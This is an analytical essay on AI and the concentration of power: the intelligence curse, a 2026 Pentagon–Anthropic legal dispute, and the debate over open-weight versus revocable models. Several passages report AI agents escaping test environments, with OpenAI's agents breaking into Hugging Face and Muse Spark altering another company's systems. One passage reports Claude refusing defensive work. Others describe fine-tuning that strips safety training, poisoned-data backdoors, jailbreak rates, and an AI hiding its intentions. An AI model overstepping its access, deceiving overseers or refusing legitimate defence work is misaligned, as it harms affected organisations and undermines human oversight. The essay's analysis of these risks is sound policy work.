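In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people or listen to them if most income came from AI and labour's share of it fell. Governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. They compare the problem to the "resource curse", the theory that oil wealth tends to make governments worse.

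| | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment | The intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | A small group | Possibly no human | Owners of AI and the states that tax them |
| Does anyone plan it? | Yes | No | No |
| Rough pace | Days to months | Years to decades | Years to decades |
| What other people lose | The chance to obstruct a takeover | Influence over institutions | Bargaining power as workers and taxpayers |

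The versions also differ in how long the AI must be held securely. Plotters need it only until they have won, perhaps a few weeks. A government that wants to draw its income from AI instead of from its citizens has to keep the AI running for decades, so it must keep replacing the chips.

### The evidence from oil

In a 2001 study of 113 states, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could spend more on patronage and security forces, and could keep taxes low, so citizens demanded less of a say.

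Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. A country may instead depend on oil because a bad government has kept other industries from growing. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began collecting the profits themselves. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. There is fairly good evidence that oil money helps authoritarian governments survive, but much weaker evidence that it destroys established democracies.

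Oil is only a loose comparison for AI, because oil money can pay soldiers but cannot replace them. The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison, because they have also replaced much of their citizens' labour. Only about a tenth of the people in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are citizens, and foreign workers, whom the government can deport, do most of the work. Bahrain has recruited many of its police abroad. During mass protests in 2011 it also brought in Saudi troops, and the monarchy survived. But the Emirates and Qatar spend generously on their citizens, which suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still want their consent.

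### People whom AI still needs

In May 1974 Protestant unionists in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government that shared power with Catholic nationalists. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army could not run the stations without skilled staff. The government collapsed after two weeks.

A ruler with a large data centre would be vulnerable to the same people. If the backup generators have two days of fuel, the ruler's retained capability against the power workers is 100% for two days and close to zero afterwards. On-site solar panels and batteries would help, but somebody has to repair them, and robots are still much worse at repairs than AI is at office work.

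Engineers who make chips have less influence in a short crisis because most of a ruler's chips would probably last more than five years without replacements. That is long enough for a coup, but to rule for decades, the ruler would need the consent of the people who make chips, many of whom live abroad.

The need for technicians weakens the claim that AI can replace everyone, but it may not help the public much. A few thousand technicians are easier to pay well, watch or threaten than millions of workers. In selectorate theory's terms, they would become the new, small winning coalition.

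### Models that refuse orders

If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers and officials would. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also says that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

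Refusal training is least reliable against a ruler who holds a model's weights irrevocably, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without needing the weights. Later models may be harder to alter this way, but a state with its own copy could keep trying, and the developer could not stop it.

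A ruler can also mislead the model with false information. A soldier in the street can see that a crowd is unarmed, but a model that directs drones from a data centre relies entirely on its camera feeds and instructions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer may also refuse to supply a model for certain uses, as Anthropic did in 2026 in a dispute with the US Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

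In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

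Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater"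 in an internal memo that later leaked.

The formal designation came on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems. The restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could still train a model to refuse some tasks, sue over a breach of contract and withhold the next model.

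### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not amount to such a risk. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial dealings.

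The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

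The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation even without a bad motive, because the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, but the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also rejected the free-speech claim.

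Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

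The majority's reading could discourage developers from training models to refuse unlawful orders. Such training also changes what a model will do, so the Pentagon could treat it as manipulation and exclude the developer, even if the developer had good reasons for it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks it will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the Washington ruling does not prevent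 other agencies from buying it.

### Whether a company should have a veto

Those who see the supplier's veto as a safeguard can point out that, until a court disagrees, "all lawful uses" in practice means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful. Surveillance programmes are often secret, so a court may not hear of them for years. A company that refuses in advance is withholding its cooperation, as La Boétie recommended individuals do.

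Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures against it would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The opposing view is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. Michael made a similar complaint when he said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call it in real time if it needed an exception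 to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond those limits.

These objections are strong against a company that can secretly change a model or switch it off during an operation. Such a company might stop a coup, but it could also carry one out, which is one of the dangers Davidson and his co-authors describe. The objections are much weaker against a company that states its terms openly, has no off switch and offers to help the customer leave. Anthropic was such a supplier, according to the California court's account of the facts.

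But its refusal was also a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and a government can run open-weight models without asking any company. A company's refusal could reliably stop a government only if every capable developer imposed the same limits, or if that company were the only possible supplier, in which case its executives would have power over military policy that voters could not take away.

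## Whether AI capability should stay revocable

Anyone who can withdraw a dangerous AI model can also withdraw a useful one, such as a hospital's. People who want AI to stay revocable therefore have to decide who should hold that power and how to prevent its abuse.

The dispute became prominent in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled limits on open-weight models, and that the American government wanted to protect investment in the country's frontier AI models. Companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

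### The case for copies that nobody can recall

Supporters of irrevocable, widely held capability argue roughly as follows:

1. Providers and governments treat people better if those people can leave.
2. People can leave only if they hold a capability that the provider or government cannot withdraw.
3. If many people hold one, no single order can disable everyone.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm that some holders will do.

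Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their AI to "free yeomen" and people who rent it to "corporate serfs". Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models limit a government's ability to interfere with access to information. Cursor's dispute with OpenAI gives the argument some support, since Cursor had substitutes and reached a new agreement.

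But leaving can also reduce the pressure on a bad supplier. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that service on Nigeria's railways stayed poor despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched. If banks and ministries with skilled staff move to their own models, small firms that still rent may lose their strongest allies. This risk is a better reason to help small firms leave too than to keep everyone dependent.

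The suspension of Claude Fable 5, which cut off every customer within hours, is the best evidence for distributing copies of model weights widely. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* supports open weights because they prevent one government from switching off another country's capability overnight.

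However, no single update can repair every copy of a model that cannot be revoked. Suppose 2,000 hospitals run the same open model and somebody discovers that it confuses two drugs. Each hospital would have to hear about the fault and install the correction itself, whereas the provider of a hosted model could correct it for all of them in an afternoon.

Identical copies can also share a hidden fault. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites research showing that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. There is no public evidence that a state has planted one in a Chinese model, but users can hardly rule it out. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that researchers anywhere can inspect published weights. This helps testers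 find dangers they know to look for, but it is much less useful for finding a trigger that only its author knows.

A free model may also make its users dependent in a new way. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives away the weights to sell the technology around them. A ministry that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud depends on Alibaba, while one that runs it on its own servers can still switch suppliers.

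A breach at Hugging Face shows why a defender might want a model that no provider can restrict. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as it did with Mythos 5, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

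### The case for keeping a recall

People who want to keep dangerous capability revocable argue that:

1. Some models can do serious harm, or soon will.
2. Tests before release will miss some of these dangers.
3. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights.
4. Nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

They conclude that a developer should not publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model without strong evidence that it is safe, because nobody could correct a mistake afterward.

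Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a company running a closed model can monitor its use, revoke access and change what it may do. He said that after an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands." NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports this testimony alongside criticism from Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, who in November 2026 accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in hosted models, but Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter also have one in open models.

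Amodei's stated position is also milder than LeCun suggests. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Developers of closed models used their control several times in 2026 to pause work or withhold a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's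 *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

The companies could take these steps because the weights were on machines they controlled. Moonshot could also have cancelled the release of Kimi K3's weights before it published them on 27 July 2026. If it had found a serious danger the next day, it could only have taken down its own download page and asked people to delete their copies.

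Withdrawing an AI model after its release can do little to stop its spread. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its developer eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

Recalling a model has limits even when the model is hosted. OpenAI's control over its agents did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because someone first had to notice what the agents were doing. A recall can shorten a long misuse campaign, but it does little against an attack that lasts only a few days.

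### What the evidence of misuse shows

Criminals use open models. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The number of countries does not show how much the model helped or whether the hackers could have used something else.

Many open models are also released with weak safeguards. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's most secure model and found that it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. American comparison models complied with 8%, according to the Manhattan Institute. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so an open model need not have weak safeguards at release.

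Closed models caused several of the most alarming incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered an outside company's systems. The open model Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, but did not break into anyone else's site. These were accidents during testing, and are weak evidence of how often criminals misuse either type of model.

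The worry about biology depends more on forecasts. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences might take years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects a smaller disaster to come first. Most attempts at bioterrorism have killed nobody, and he argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective. He expects the first few deaths to prompt governments to act.

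Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small disaster before a large one. Waiting for the first attack before banning open models has another weakness, because the ban could stop the next release but would not remove the model that helped the attacker. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for hacking, where attacks are frequent and defenders can repair software, than for biology.

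### Safeguards that a user can remove

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain or directly alter the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without their original safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model.

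MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked such a modified Chinese model for help starting a pandemic. The model no longer refused, but the test does not show that its answer would have worked.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive retraining. One method, TAR, repeatedly retrains a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that such retraining works less well. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that modest changes to the attack could defeat TAR.

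It may be safer never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

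*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes tamper-resistant safeguards as promising but at an early stage. A developer who publishes a very capable model today should therefore assume that some users will remove its protections.

### How much risk a release adds

Criminals had other tools before open models existed, so a fair assessment of a release considers only the risk it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose a test for this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst identifies a threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and examines existing defences. She then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states her assumptions.

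Criminals could already write fraudulent emails, and filters already caught many of them. An analyst would have to show that an open model's emails fooled more people or got past the filters, not just that the model could write them. Kapoor and his co-authors found that the research of the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. They also listed the inability to withdraw access among the features that distinguish open models from closed ones.

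OpenAI made a similar comparison before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. It retrained the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, compared it with models already available and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard is a moving target, because each release changes what the next one has to beat. Suppose a developer may publish any model that is up to 5% more dangerous than the worst one already public. After ten such releases, the danger could have grown by a factor of

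1.05^10 ≈ 1.63,

or 63%, without any developer having taken a large step.

A comparison with closed models can also understate the risk, because their providers can still withdraw them. Suppose two models, one open and one hosted, both start by causing one unit of harm a month, and improving defences halve that rate every six months. If nobody can withdraw the open model, its total harm approaches

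6 / ln 2 ≈ 8.7 units.

If the provider withdraws the hosted model after two months, its total is

8.7 × (1 − 2^(−2/6)) ≈ 1.8 units.

The open model eventually does nearly five times as much harm, though the two models would have seemed equally dangerous in a test on the first day. The figures are invented, and the difference would shrink if criminals could easily switch to another model after the recall.

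Models have become much better at hacking since 2024, and some developers now build comparisons of this kind into their release rules. In December 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests, as Transformer observed. A year later, on 3 December 2026, it published a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It judges a model separately in each area, and Inc. Russia describes three levels:

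| The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by its ethics committee, possibly with a release in stages |
| At least equal to the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin; otherwise a delay, a different version or reduced abilities |

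DeepSeek will also make separate decisions about hosted access and downloadable weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before it publishes weights, it plans to test the model without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters would not come with the download. This plan sensibly accounts for the difference between the two kinds of release. But DeepSeek's own committee makes the decision, and the levels will rise as competitors publish stronger models.

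### What a ban could reach

A law cannot retrieve every copy of a published model, but it can make the copies harder to find and use. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

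MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed a safety assessment. Under his proposal, the government could order Hugging Face to stop distributing such a model and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running it. He compares this with gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because models, unlike guns, can be copied for almost nothing. But Kimi K3 needs about 16 H200 chips, so a ban that reached cloud companies would make it hard for most people who had saved the model to run it. The ban would hardly affect a small model that runs on a laptop.

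A ban would also need to define what it covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat a copy that an American company runs on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a later version hosted in Europe. It recommends that regulators punish harmful conduct instead. Amodei also sees little safety benefit in barring American businesses from Chinese models, because the actors he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

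Brookings' commentary warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and give other countries the lead. Requiring the same safety test for both would not obviously penalise open models, particularly if less capable models from start-ups and universities were exempt, as in the proposals Amodei supports. Yet the voluntary American review of new models apparently leaves out open ones. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to test that model less rigorously than the closed Muse Spark 1.1. He is right, because testing before publication is the last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

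### Limits on the power to recall

Developers and governments could also delay permanent release or make recall harder to abuse. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, competition law would let them cooperate on security. If a laboratory first offered each model as a hosted service, it could watch for misuse and withdraw the model before anyone else had a copy.

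The delay would have to be short to attract users. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only about six months, so a leading closed model would fall behind existing open models if its developer waited much longer. Six months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but not to prepare for a new biological threat.

Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which most models stay open but those above a risk threshold go only to verified researchers. UK Biobank, a large store of medical data, controls access similarly. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment in which they work with the model without receiving the weights. A model in a sandbox can still be recalled, but a verified researcher who downloads the weights could leak them, as somebody did with LLaMA within about a week of its release. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too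 dangerous for any tier of open release.

A recall could also require the agreement of several parties. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among five people so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Suppose a model runs only on sealed hardware and needs a new key every month, which three of five organisations must issue together. The model stops only if at least three of them refuse. If k of n organisations must agree to a renewal, n − k + 1 of them can block it, so a rule requiring four of five would let any two cut off the holder.

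If each organisation independently had a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three would do so is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.9%.

A single keyholder would give in 10% of the time. In a real emergency, if each of five keyholders had a 90% chance of acting promptly, at least three would do so about 99% of the time. But five American companies would not be independent, because their government could send them all the same order. Choosing organisations in different countries would help, though they might disagree about what counts as an emergency. No leading developer appears to have adopted such a system, and it could not recall unencrypted weights that people already have.

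Courts could also limit how long a government can suspend access to a model. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, the US government could still have cut off customers' access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, but it would have needed a judge's approval to continue the suspension beyond 26 June. The actual controls lasted until 30 June.

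Public compute could help people who cannot afford their own chips, and the companies behind the July letter ask governments to expand access to it. A public computing centre could offer several open models, and the law could require the centre to give users notice, reasons and an appeal before excluding them. The centre could also withdraw a dangerous model from everyone it served. A university in a stable democracy might reasonably accept this arrangement. An opposition newspaper would have more reason to keep a small model of its own, because it may criticise the government that pays for the centre.

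### When the holder is an AI system

An AI system could itself hold capability that nobody can revoke if it controlled copies of its weights, machines to run them and money to pay for electricity. The usual reasons for protecting a holder would not apply unless the system had interests that deserved protection, which is disputed. Alexander is willing to wait for evidence before restricting criminals' access to open models, but he would prepare for a hostile AI without waiting, because a capable one would hide its intentions until it was ready. OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 have already escaped test environments, though that is far from supporting themselves for months. A system that could support itself would still depend on chips, power and people to make repairs, so humans could stop it if they found its machines and agreed to act. But if its weights were public, somebody else could start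 another copy.
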